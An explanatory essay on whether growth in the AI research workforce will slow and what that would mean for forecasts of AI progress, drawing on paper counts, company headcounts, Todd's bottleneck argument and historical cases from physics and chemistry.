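# Will the AI research workforce stop growing, and what would that do to forecasts of AI progress?

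## Why forecasts depend on the number of researchers

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from two inputs, computing power and research. Computing power, or compute, comes from the chips on which companies train and run their models. Research finds better ways to use those chips. Both have grown fast, and forecasters commonly assume this growth will continue for at least a few more years. But research still depends heavily on people, and the research workforce, meaning the people whose work advances AI capabilities, cannot keep growing indefinitely.

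The size of that workforce matters more if each researcher makes discoveries more slowly over time, as the record of other fields suggests. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats a field's rate of progress as the number of researchers multiplied by how much progress each produces. Its best example is Moore's Law, the growth of about 35% a year for nearly half a century in the number of transistors on a chip. By the time the paper was written, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because each researcher's productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year. The paper also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, with similar declines for treatments of cancer and heart disease.

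If AI research behaves in the same way, steady progress needs an ever larger research effort. For illustration, a workforce of 10,000 that doubled every two years would pass 10 million, roughly the population of Portugal, in twenty years. If it doubled every year, it would get there in ten. Growth has to slow long before that, so forecasters need to know when it will slow and whether anything will make up for the missing researchers by then.

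### Todd's bottleneck argument

Benjamin Todd bases a forecast on this problem in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

The total compute available for training and running AI grows about threefold a year, and Todd expects that to last until at least 2028. After that, chip production limits growth. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, so there is little left to divert from mobile phones. New factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. Todd thinks ASML's output could limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips themselves improving by 30%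 a year, compute would then grow by only about 50% a year.

Todd makes a similar argument about people, with weaker evidence. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant rate of progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. The field's workforce has grown roughly that way. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled over the same period, and the number of machine-learning papers per year has roughly doubled every two years. But Todd argues that if the workforce has to double every one to three years, the talent pool will eventually run out.

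Neither of his figures measures the size of the research workforce, which he concedes is hard to define. A company's staff includes salespeople. The doubling of papers comes from a 2022 article by Mario Krenn and colleagues, so it describes the field before ChatGPT, and it includes many papers that have nothing to do with the most capable models.

Todd thinks growth in the AI research workforce can "easily continue to the end of the decade" and will probably start to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. He bases this mostly on the trend so far, in which AI companies have expanded quickly and new ones have joined them, and he does not expect a shortage of talent to limit growth before 2030. He calls this his "read" and does not estimate the size of the talent pool. How easy it would be to sustain the growth depends a good deal on how quickly the workforce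 doubles. Doubling every two years from 2026 to 2030 would require four times as many researchers, which seems attainable for a small field. Doubling every year would require sixteen times as many, and I would not call that easy.

Together, the two premises imply that progress will slow between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI systems have taken over enough of the research by then. Todd guesses that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if growth in compute alone slowed, and five to seven if growth in both inputs slowed dramatically. Absent a major pause, his very rough odds are 40% for AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower route that arrives before 2036, and 30% for everything else. He says these odds can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

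Todd expects any slowdown to be gradual. In his middle scenario, progress slows from about 2029, but AI still learns to automate coding a few years later. The limits could also ease. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on new capacity and equipment in five years, and an industry earning trillions could pay for much more. More money would expand chip capacity faster than it would train new researchers.

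### Growth rates, stocks and curves

A quantity's yearly growth rate is its change over a year as a share of its starting value. Its doubling time is the number of years it takes to double at that rate, which equals the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Converting growth rates to doubling times makes the growth of different quantities comparable.

| Quantity | Source | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
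|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training and running AI | 80,000 Hours | 3 | 8 months |
| The same, if chip production binds | 80,000 Hours | 1.5 | 1.7 years |
| OpenAI staff, 2021 to March 2025 | 80,000 Hours | about 1.8 | 1.2 years |
| Machine-learning papers per year | 80,000 Hours | 1.4 | 2 years |
| Researchers behind Moore's Law | Bloom and colleagues | 1.07 | 10 years |

The number of chip researchers doubled about once a decade, a rate that a profession can sustain for a working lifetime. The figures for AI researchers show growth five to eight times faster.

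The number of researchers at work is a stock, and the people who join and leave each year are flows. People often confuse the two and mistake steady hiring for a steady growth rate. If a company with 1,000 researchers adds 1,000 every year, its growth rate drops from 100% to 50% to 33%. The opposite mistake is to measure the workforce by counting everyone who has ever published a paper. That total can never fall, so it hides a slowdown for years.

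Exponential growth means the same growth rate every year. A logistic curve starts out that way, but its growth rate shrinks as the quantity approaches a ceiling, written K. Suppose the ceiling is 100,000 researchers and growth starts at 40% a year. At 10,000 researchers, the rate is 36% and the field is adding 3,600 people a year. At 50,000, the rate has halved to 20%, but the field is adding 10,000 people a year, the most it ever will. At 90,000, the rate is 4% and the field is again adding 3,600 a year. So the field can be adding more people than ever when its growth rate has already halved. Saturation means a lasting fall in the growth rate near a ceiling, so one slow year is not enough to establish it.

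### Software efficiency and automated research

Researchers affect a forecast mainly through software efficiency (S), which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Companies can increase compute itself by buying chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than total compute, and better algorithms have made that training compute go about three times further each year. Together, these raise effective compute about twelvefold a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. In both estimates, software efficiency accounts for a little under half of the growth, measured in doublings.

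This is enough to check Todd's guess. If compute and software efficiency each triple every year, effective compute rises ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year while software efficiency still triples, the same two-year gain takes 2.9 years, close to the bottom of his range of three to five. The longer times in his range make sense because researchers need compute for experiments, so slower compute growth also slows software progress. If software efficiency also grows only 1.5-fold a year, the gain takes 5.4 years, within his range of five to seven.

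The second 1.5 is the weak point, because the argument doesn't show that a slower-growing workforce would cut software efficiency growth by that much. Showing this requires an equation linking researchers to progress. Under other assumptions, the workforce matters much less. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In its back-of-the-envelope calculation, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of task length by about 45% if research labour keeps growing as before, and by 50% if labour growth slows too. Two years of progress would take 3.6 years in the first case and 4 in the second. The shock is milder than Todd's, but the contrast is still large. The labour slowdown adds less than half a year, whereas Todd's ranges imply about two years.

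Automating research means having AI systems, instead of people, do research tasks such as reading the literature, proposing changes to an algorithm, writing the code and running the tests. This goes further than assistance, because a company still has to find and hire a programmer who works twice as fast with an AI tool.

AI researchers matter to forecasts because their number could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Chip research took over four decades to grow 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI systems could do the work of human researchers, effective compute growing tenfold a year would allow 18 times as many of them in a little over a year. They acknowledge that part of that compute growth comes from extra spending; without it, their figures imply about two years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency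 gains to births in a human workforce, since they let the same chips run more AI researchers. The same paper also gives the main reason for caution, which is that if some essential tasks still need people, growth slows as humans become the limiting factor. Experiments also take compute and time, however many researchers there are.

Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, are counting on automation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing to go public as a plan centered on AI that improves AI.

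### Fewer hires, slower growth, slower progress

People often conflate the claims that the number of AI researchers will stop rising, that its growth will slow, and that AI progress will slow. Each claim needs its own evidence.

OpenAI shows how easily the first two can be confused. In January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "dramatically slow down" its hiring. He was describing slower hiring, not a freeze, and Futurism quotes him as wanting to "hire more slowly but keep hiring". Two months later, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a report that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year, across product development, engineering, research and sales. Its staff had grown by about half from March 2025 to March 2026, well below its earlier pace. The reported plan would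 more than reverse that slowdown. Neither the speech nor the plan includes a figure for how many of the new staff would do research.

How slower hiring affects research depends on the reason for it. Futurism reported Altman's remarks alongside OpenAI's losses of billions of dollars a quarter. A company that stops hiring because it is short of money will probably get less research done. According to IT Brief UK, Altman's reason was that OpenAI expects AI tools to let it do much more with fewer people. If he is right, headcount growth could fall while research output keeps rising.

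Progress can also slow while headcount climbs. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet economy-wide productivity growth has declined somewhat. Forecasters therefore can't infer accelerating progress from a growing workforce without also considering how much each researcher produces.

Progress can also continue with a fixed headcount. If chip research had stayed at its early-1970s size, an eighteenth of what it later became, growth would have been slower than the actual 35% a year but faster than the 2% that a proportional reduction would give. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so fast because the effort grew so fast. A smaller workforce would have used up the easier ideas more slowly, leaving better ones for each researcher to find.

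### The order of the steps

A forecaster testing the assumption that the workforce will keep growing has to work through the steps in order, because a mistake at one step carries into all the later ones.

1. Decide whom to count. A figure for all OpenAI staff and a figure for all authors of machine-learning papers can differ in growth rate as well as in size.
2. Find comparison cases, earlier research fields whose growth might resemble AI's, and see how long their fast growth lasted.
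3. Fit a growth curve to the count, and check whether the data can tell an exponential from the early part of a logistic curve.
4. Estimate the ceiling from evidence outside the curve, such as the supply of qualified people and the money to pay them.
5. Turn the workforce into a rate of progress, allowing for ideas that get harder to find.
6. Add compute, which limits how many of those ideas anyone can test.
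7. Add automated research labour, and work out whether it arrives before the growth in human researchers gives out.

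## Deciding what to count

Nobody keeps a register of the AI research workforce, so forecasters rely on existing counts, such as those of papers, authors, conference submissions, doctorates and company staff. In recent figures, the field's estimated doubling time ranges from eight months to eleven years, depending on the measure used.

### Papers

The broadest current count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of AI statistics. It counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, the latest year in the series. The total grew by an average of 8.8% a year, which doubles it every eight years. In 2024 it grew by only 6.3%, and at that pace doubling takes eleven years. Todd's two-year doubling is based on preprints in the arXiv repository, and that total also rises when researchers who used to publish elsewhere start posting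 there.

Stanford HAI took its papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and used a program that reads titles and abstracts to identify the AI ones. This broad count included 40.9% of all computer-science publications in 2024, with about 34,000 on generative AI and 118,000 on computer vision (a paper can carry several labels). The share of AI papers with no known country jumped to 39.3% that year, probably because the database's records changed. Changes like that could easily lower the measured growth rate of AI papers by two or three percentage points.

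Paper counts also miss much of the work at frontier companies. Industry produced 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers with a known affiliation. It contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, even though its share of notable new models kept growing. The most likely explanation is that companies now publish less of their best work. If so, the number of papers can level off while the research behind the leading models grows.

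Counting only papers from selective conferences gives a narrower measure, closer to the research that frontier companies use. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted the main-track papers accepted from 2017 to 2025 by five such conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (machine learning in general), CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language).

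| Year | Accepted papers | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,445 | |
| 2018 | 3,614 | 48% |
| 2019 | 5,438 | 50% |
| 2020 | 6,389 | 17% |
| 2021 | 7,875 | 23% |
| 2022 | 8,733 | 11% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 39% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 38% |

The average growth rate is 29.9% a year, a doubling every 2.7 years. The rate fell from an average of 34% a year from 2017 to 2021 to 26% from 2021 to 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban describe growth as moderate up to 2021 and faster from 2022, which is true of the number of papers added each year but not of the growth rate. Curve fitting is needed to judge whether the fall in the rate is the start of a logistic curve.

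The measured growth rate also depends on which conference is counted. Over the eight years, ICLR's output grew nearly nineteenfold, doubling about every two years, while CVPR's grew less than fourfold, doubling about every four. ACL accepted fewer papers in 2020, 2022 and 2024 than in the year before, but rebounded each time. A forecaster who looked only at ACL in any of those years might have concluded that growth had ended.

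### Submissions, authors and doctorates

Organisers decide how many papers to accept, so the accepted total partly reflects their policy and the size of the venue. Submissions respond more directly to how much people are writing, but authors usually send a rejected paper to another conference, which counts it again. If every paper has a one-in-three chance of acceptance at each attempt and its authors keep trying until it gets in, it accounts for three submissions on average. If conferences become stricter and the chance falls to one in four, the average rises to four. Total submissions eventually rise by a third, with no increase in papers or researchers. To detect this effect, a forecaster can compare total submissions with the number of distinct papers submitted across all the conferences in a year.

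Distinct authors are a better measure of people. The number of authors active in a year follows from three other quantities:

authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

Paper counts track the number of people only if authors per paper and papers per person stay in proportion. The same number of papers can involve more people if teams grow, or fewer if each person publishes more. A common mistake is to add up the author lists without removing repeats, which counts somebody with six papers six times. Technical reports on large models make this worse, since they can list hundreds of names. Removing repeats introduces other errors, because two researchers may share a name and one researcher may publish under several spellings.

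The definition of an AI paper also affects author counts. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) used publications that matched "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning" in Scopus, another database. Its dataset has 46,341 publications and 162,561 authors from 2000 to 2019. Stanford HAI's method finds more than twice as many papers in 2013 alone. The author total is also cumulative, so it gives little indication of how many were working in 2019 and none of how many are working in 2026.

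Conference attendance comes closer to a yearly count of people. Stanford HAI put it at about 101,000 across 16 conferences in 2025, including 26,000 at NeurIPS. That total counts a person twice if they went to both NeurIPS and ICML, and it includes recruiters and investors. Online tickets also made some years' totals jump, so the spike in ICML's attendance in 2021, when it met online, isn't evidence of a surge in researchers.

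The number of AI doctorates awarded each year measures the supply of newly trained people. To estimate the workforce from it, a forecaster has to add up the yearly counts and subtract the people who leave or go into other work. Students who chose AI because of ChatGPT in 2023 will mostly finish around 2028, so doctorates would keep rising for several years after interest in the field peaked. Counting doctorates also leaves out the many engineers without them whom frontier companies hire. Doctorates are therefore more useful for estimating the ceiling on the workforce than for measuring its current size.

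### Company headcounts

Staff numbers more closely track the people who build the most capable models, but companies publish them irregularly. In September 2025 Jeffrey Heninger gathered the available figures for the main frontier companies. Some came from the companies or from journalists. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, for example, news reports said that over 700 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave with him. Most of the figures came from market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ, often second-hand through blogs. These firms sell estimates of company size and do not always disclose their methods, though one is scraping LinkedIn.

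Heninger estimated that OpenAI had about 7,400 employees and was growing 2.0-fold a year. Anthropic had about 2,300 and was growing 2.4-fold, and Google DeepMind had about 6,700 and was growing 1.4-fold. Half the DeepMind figures came from a single source, and there were too few data to estimate a trend for Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Some estimates gave only a year, so Heninger dated them 1 July. Changing these dates could move a yearly growth factor by up to 0.4, as much as the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth factors.

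Heninger then extended the trends to dates taken from AI forecasts, an exercise the study calls reckless. The dates were July 2033, when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI, and July 2047, which came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. At about the same time, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, released its own database of company figures. Its staff counts implied growth of 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and 3-fold at Anthropic, and Heninger extrapolated those rates as well.

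| Company and growth factor | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2.0 | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million | 32 billion |
| Anthropic, 2.4 | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million | 600 billion |
| Google DeepMind, 1.4 | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 8 million |
| OpenAI, Epoch's data, 1.7 | 7,400 | 37,000 | 180,000 | |
| Anthropic, Epoch's data, 3 | 14,000 | 360,000 | 9.4 million | |

Heninger considered the 2033 figures large but "not completely absurd". OpenAI and Anthropic would each employ about as many people as Walmart or Amazon, and the three companies together would employ two-thirds as many people as the US technology industry does now. Heninger expected shortages of particular skills but no hard limit on hiring before 2033, and thought money would run out sooner. The 2047 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are impossible, since each exceeds the population of the Earth. Growth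 must therefore slow before then, but the figures don't show when.

Extrapolations from Epoch's data are sensitive to small differences. A growth factor of 3 instead of 2.4 gives Anthropic almost four times as many employees by 2033. Epoch's figures would make Anthropic larger than the whole US technology industry by then. For OpenAI, extrapolations from Epoch's data and from market-research estimates differ tenfold by 2033, partly because the two sources already disagreed about its current size. They matched until the end of 2023, but after that the headcounts in the media reports Epoch used were only about half the market-research estimates. Heninger could not explain the gap, but noted that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had warned against the higher numbers.

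Later figures mostly settle the matter. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by Tetley, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026. Heninger's trend implies more than 10,000 for that month and Epoch's implies about 3,700, so the market-research estimates were far too high. OpenAI had grown by about half over the preceding year, which was slower than either trend. Even if it reaches the 8,000 staff it reportedly planned for the end of 2026, it will have less than half the 18,000 that Heninger's trend implies.

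Anthropic's filing to go public is a better source for its headcount. The filing lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Headcount therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, midway between the two estimates. Heninger's trend would have given about 5,700 people on that date and Epoch's about 6,100, so both were slightly high. Anthropic grew even faster when it was much smaller. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* records a rise from 85 to 300 employees in less than a year.

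Press figures can be out of date even when they are reported in good faith. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026, put the company's headcount at about 3,000. If that was right, the company grew by more than three-quarters in the four and a half months before the date in its filing. More likely, the 3,000 was already out of date. A forecaster who combined it with the figure in the filing would conclude that headcount was growing nearly fivefold a year, when most of that growth probably came from the mismatch. The usual sign of this error is a sudden jump where the data switch from one source to another.

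Epoch AI's *AI companies*, the current version of its database, relies on public statements and media reports, and rates each figure as "Confident" or "Likely". It aims to count full-time, permanent staff and exclude part-time data contractors, though its sources do not always separate the two in the same way. OpenAI's total also includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, while many of the people who do those jobs for Google DeepMind work elsewhere in Google. The totals of 6,700 for DeepMind and 4,500 for OpenAI are therefore not directly comparable, and DeepMind's lead in researchers may be even larger than the roughly 50% difference between them.

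A researcher who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic raises Anthropic's headcount without adding anybody to the workforce, so one company can grow faster than the field. To avoid overestimating the field's growth, forecasters should add up the headcounts of as many companies as possible at the same date.

### Research staff at the frontier companies

Most forecasts of the best models require the number of people doing research at these companies, which the company totals above do not separate out. Job postings give some indication. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles open at several companies in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, with especially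 fast growth in openings for technical staff who help customers use the products.

These shares describe the people a company wants to hire rather than its current staff, and one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none. The research category is also narrow, since some of the people who build training systems or design chips are counted as engineers but still advance capabilities. So 12% is probably well below the share of Anthropic's staff who belong in the research workforce. How the shares change over time is more informative than their level. If sales takes a growing share of new hires, research staff grow more slowly than total staff.

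Counting all of Anthropic's employees could greatly overstate the growth of its research staff. If half of its 940 employees did research at the end of 2024, and 30% of its 5,300 did in September 2026, research staff would have grown from 470 to 1,590. That is 2.0-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold a year for all staff. Both shares are guesses. Over five years at those rates, total staff would grow 140-fold and research staff 32-fold.

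Epoch's archive of job postings could narrow this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the archive saves Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings daily. A forecaster who tracks the research share of these postings over several years, and checks it against staff profiles, can at least tell whether the guessed shares are moving in the right direction.

### New researchers and new labels

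A count of AI researchers can rise because it starts to include people who were already doing research. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers with a language-model keyword at the five conferences nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, from 944 to 3,720, while the total number of accepted papers rose by only 63%. Much of the apparent growth must have come from work that would otherwise have appeared under another heading.

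Some of this growth is real. A machine translation specialist who starts training large language models has joined the research workforce if their earlier work did little for AI capabilities in general, but a statistician who starts calling the same regression "machine learning" has not. We can't distinguish these cases by keyword, but the totals help. If one topic grows quickly while the wider field grows slowly, most of the topic's new researchers came from neighboring topics, which should then shrink or stall. At ACL, papers on machine translation peaked in 2019 and have been flat since 2022.

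Scientists who use AI distort the count more, because there are so many of them. According to the United Nations University's summary of Stanford's 2026 report, AI-related natural-science papers grew 26% in 2025. That is four times the growth rate of AI papers in computer science the year before. A biologist who uses a neural network to sort images of cells may do excellent science but does not make the next model more capable. A count that includes such people mainly tracks how fast other fields adopt AI. Adoption can keep rising long after recruitment into AI research has stalled, and it can stop rising once most scientists use the tools, whether or not recruitment has stalled.

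Loose thresholds have a similar effect. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has grouped the scientific literature into clusters of related papers and counted a cluster as AI-related if more than 10% of its papers were. That is reasonable for mapping where AI is spreading, but it would be a very poor measure of the workforce. If the AI-related share of a 1,000-paper cluster rose from 9% to 11%, the total would grow by 1,000 papers, although only 20 more were AI-related.

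### Papers written with AI

AI tools can also raise paper counts without any hiring. If a language model drafts the text, searches the literature or writes the code for an experiment, the same researcher can finish more papers in a year. In the equation above, papers per author goes up while the number of authors stays the same.

The best-measured evidence on output concerns natural scientists who use AI in their research, not papers written by AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods and checked its classifications against those of human experts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those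 who did not. Their teams were also smaller, averaging 5.6 people instead of 6.9, mostly because they had fewer junior researchers.

Together, the two differences mean that each AI-assisted paper represented roughly a quarter as many researchers as an ordinary one. Selection may explain part of this, since productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues still found a gap when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so selection is less likely to explain all of it. A bigger problem for forecasters is that most of the data predate chatbots. The most common methods in the sample were older ones, such as support vector machines and convolutional networks, and the study left out computer science. It shows that output per person can vary enough to make a headcount based on papers unreliable, but it doesn't give the right correction for AI research in 2026.

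AI tools could make publications grow much faster than the workforce. Suppose a field has a fixed number of researchers, and those who use AI tools publish three times as much as the others. If the share of users rises from 10% to 50% over four years, total output rises by two-thirds, or nearly 14% a year. That is faster than the growth of AI publications in Stanford HAI's series.

To detect this, a forecaster can track the number of distinct authors as well as papers. A rise in papers per author after 2022, especially among people who already published regularly, would suggest that tools are helping researchers produce papers. Author counts can also mislead, because easier writing lets people publish who could not have done so before, some of whom were already doing research. Payroll figures avoid this problem, but they leave out any research that AI systems do, so a forecast has to add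 that separately as automated research labour.

### Three doubling times from one field

The figures with a usable level and growth rate spread widely.

| Measure | Source | Latest level | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science | Stanford HAI | 258,000 (2024) | 6% | 11 years |
| Papers at five conferences | Khanbayov and Kurban | 19,800 (2025) | 30% | 2.7 years |
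| Google DeepMind staff | Heninger | 6,700 (September 2025) | 40% | 2.1 years |
| OpenAI staff | Tetley | 4,500 (March 2026) | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Anthropic staff | EconoTimes | 5,300 (September 2026) | 170% | 8 months |

The numbers of papers, authors and research staff can grow at different rates. The five conferences accepted 7,875 papers in 2021 and 19,800 in 2025, a doubling time of 3.0 years.

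Estimating the number of authors from the number of papers requires assumptions about authors per paper and papers per author. Suppose the average paper had four authors in 2021 and five in 2025, and the average author appeared on 1.5 papers in 2021 and 2.2 in 2025. Then there were 21,000 authors in 2021 (7,875 × 4 ÷ 1.5) and 45,000 in 2025 (19,800 × 5 ÷ 2.2). The number of authors would have doubled every 3.6 years, more slowly than the number of papers, because papers per author rose faster than authors per paper. If authors per paper had risen faster instead, the number of authors would have doubled more quickly than the number of papers.

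If the guess above is right, Anthropic's frontier research staff grew from 470 people at the end of 2024 to 1,590 in September 2026, doubling about once a year.

Paper counts are suitable for forecasting how much there will be to read and review. They are a poor guide to the number of researchers, and they get worse as AI tools spread. They still have some use as a check, since the workforce is unlikely to be growing fast if the field's best conferences have stopped growing.

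Research staff at frontier companies are the right input for forecasting the most capable models over the next two or three years. They have the compute to test ideas at scale, and their work directly affects the software efficiency of the leading systems. One company is too small a sample, so a forecaster should combine the research staff of all the frontier companies, using a range such as 20% to 50% for the share of employees who do research.

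For forecasts of ten years or more, the number of distinct authors is more useful, because it is closer to the pool from which companies recruit. The staff trend cannot continue at its present rate for that long. If both trends in the example continued, by about 2033 Anthropic alone would employ more researchers than published at all five conferences combined. This is not impossible, since companies can recruit from physics or software engineering and many of their researchers never publish, but anyone forecasting it needs to explain where the researchers would come from. A sensible forecast would start with the current growth rate of frontier research staff and lower it towards that of the wider pool, at a speed that depends on how much of the pool companies have already hired.

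## Comparison cases: physics and chemistry

Physics and chemistry have long records that can help us judge how long fast growth in the AI research workforce might last and what might follow it. American physics boomed after the Second World War, and then its yearly output of doctorates fell by nearly half within a decade. In chemistry, by contrast, the number of new compounds reported each year has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century, despite two world wars.

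### Price's law of scientific growth

The best-known early evidence that science grows exponentially comes from Derek de Solla Price, who taught mathematics in Singapore in the late 1940s and later became a historian of science. While his college built a new library, he kept the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in his bedroom, stacked by decade from 1665, and the height of the stacks rose exponentially (Keats, *The Science of Science*). By 1963, when he published *Little Science, Big Science*, he had turned this into a general law. As Pendlebury summarises it in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century, which is growth of 5% to 7% a year.

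When a profession grows this fast, most of the people who have ever belonged to it are still alive. Price, in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, put the share at 80 to 90% for scientists. For example, if the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting work, about 88% are still alive, because only one in eight started more than 45 years ago.

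Price did not think this could continue. Science had already grown about 100,000-fold. Another hundredfold increase, which would take 66 to 100 years at a doubling every 10 to 15 years, would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price* quotes his conclusion that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. Growth therefore had to become logistic, and he suspected the slowdown had already begun.

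Price was half right, because growth slowed but showed no sign of reaching a ceiling. According to the OECD's *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*, the number of papers published each year doubled every nine years from the end of the war until the mid-1970s, and every 15 years after that. Yearly growth fell from about 8% to a little under 5% roughly a decade after Price's book, then stayed there until at least 2020. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, point out that Price had expected the world to run short of both money and talent for research.

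Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) studied a longer period in *Growth rates of modern science*. They combined four publication databases and used a statistical model to find the years in which the growth rate changed.

| Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.9% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.6% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.8% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.1% | 14.0 years |

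Growth slowed around 1881 and sped up again around 1952. The researchers link this slow third period to economic depressions and the two world wars. A single logistic curve cannot speed up again after slowing, and a chain of exponentials fitted the data far better. Someone who fitted a logistic curve in 1940 could easily have mistaken the temporary slowdown for the approach to a ceiling.

The study shows no slowdown in the 1970s, probably because it uses cumulative totals, which hide slowdowns for years. If yearly output had long been growing by 8% a year and suddenly slowed to 4.7%, the cumulative total would still be growing by more than 6% a year a decade later.

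Growth can be much faster from a small base. Bornmann and colleagues mention a rate of 22.8% a year in the technical sciences between 1793 and 1810, enough for a 33-fold increase. However, three of the four databases had no usable data for most of those years, so the researchers had to estimate the missing values.

These are all counts of papers, but over the long run they seem to track the number of scientists reasonably well. Bornmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who followed the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists. Fanelli and Larivière found that, after adjusting for co-authors, scientists publish no more than they did a century ago, and mostly less. The number of scientists must therefore have grown at least as fast as the number of papers.

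### The boom and bust in American physics

The number of people entering a field can change sharply. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found that the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States doubled every 13 years between 1890 and 1941. From 1945 to 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, or grew about 50% a year, which is comparable to recent growth at AI companies.

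That comparison overstates the growth of physics, because 1945 was a wartime low. According to Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, American universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year just before the war and about 500 in 1951. Measured from the prewar level, the number doubled roughly every six years. A forecaster can check for this kind of exaggeration by moving the starting date back a few years and seeing whether the growth rate falls sharply.

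President Eisenhower cut military research spending in 1953, and physics doctorates stayed between 500 and 600 a year for the rest of the decade. A logistic curve fitted in 1959 would have put the ceiling near 600. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in 1957, and the United States responded by paying to train many more scientists. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 funded about 1,750 graduate fellowships a year, when the country produced only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. By 1970 universities were awarding about 1,600 physics doctorates a year, a number that had grown 12% a year over the decade, doubling every six years.

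The case for this spending rested partly on a misleading claim, repeated by officials, journalists and physicists, that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. Kaiser traced the figure to reports whose data supported it only if one counted engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one.

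Physics doctorates peaked in 1971. Kaiser puts the fall by 1980 at 47%, while Hecht's rounder figures, from 1,600 to about 1,000, give 37%. Several things went wrong at once:

- **Funding.** The armed forces had paid for 98% of academic physics research in 1954, according to Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*. In the 1960s Pentagon auditors decided that basic research gave a poor return, and in 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research with no direct military use. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy led to further cuts in the early 1970s.
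- **The draft.** The military ended draft deferments for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later, after two decades in which science students could stay in class.
- **Jobs.** At the American Physical Society's 1968 meeting, nearly 1,000 applicants competed for 253 advertised jobs. In 1971, 1,053 competed for 53.

The United States had far more people who could do physics than jobs for them, although in 1964 the American Institute of Physics (AIP) had forecast a shortage of 20,000 physicists by 1970. Todd worries that AI companies will exhaust the pool of talent, but physics ran short of jobs first.

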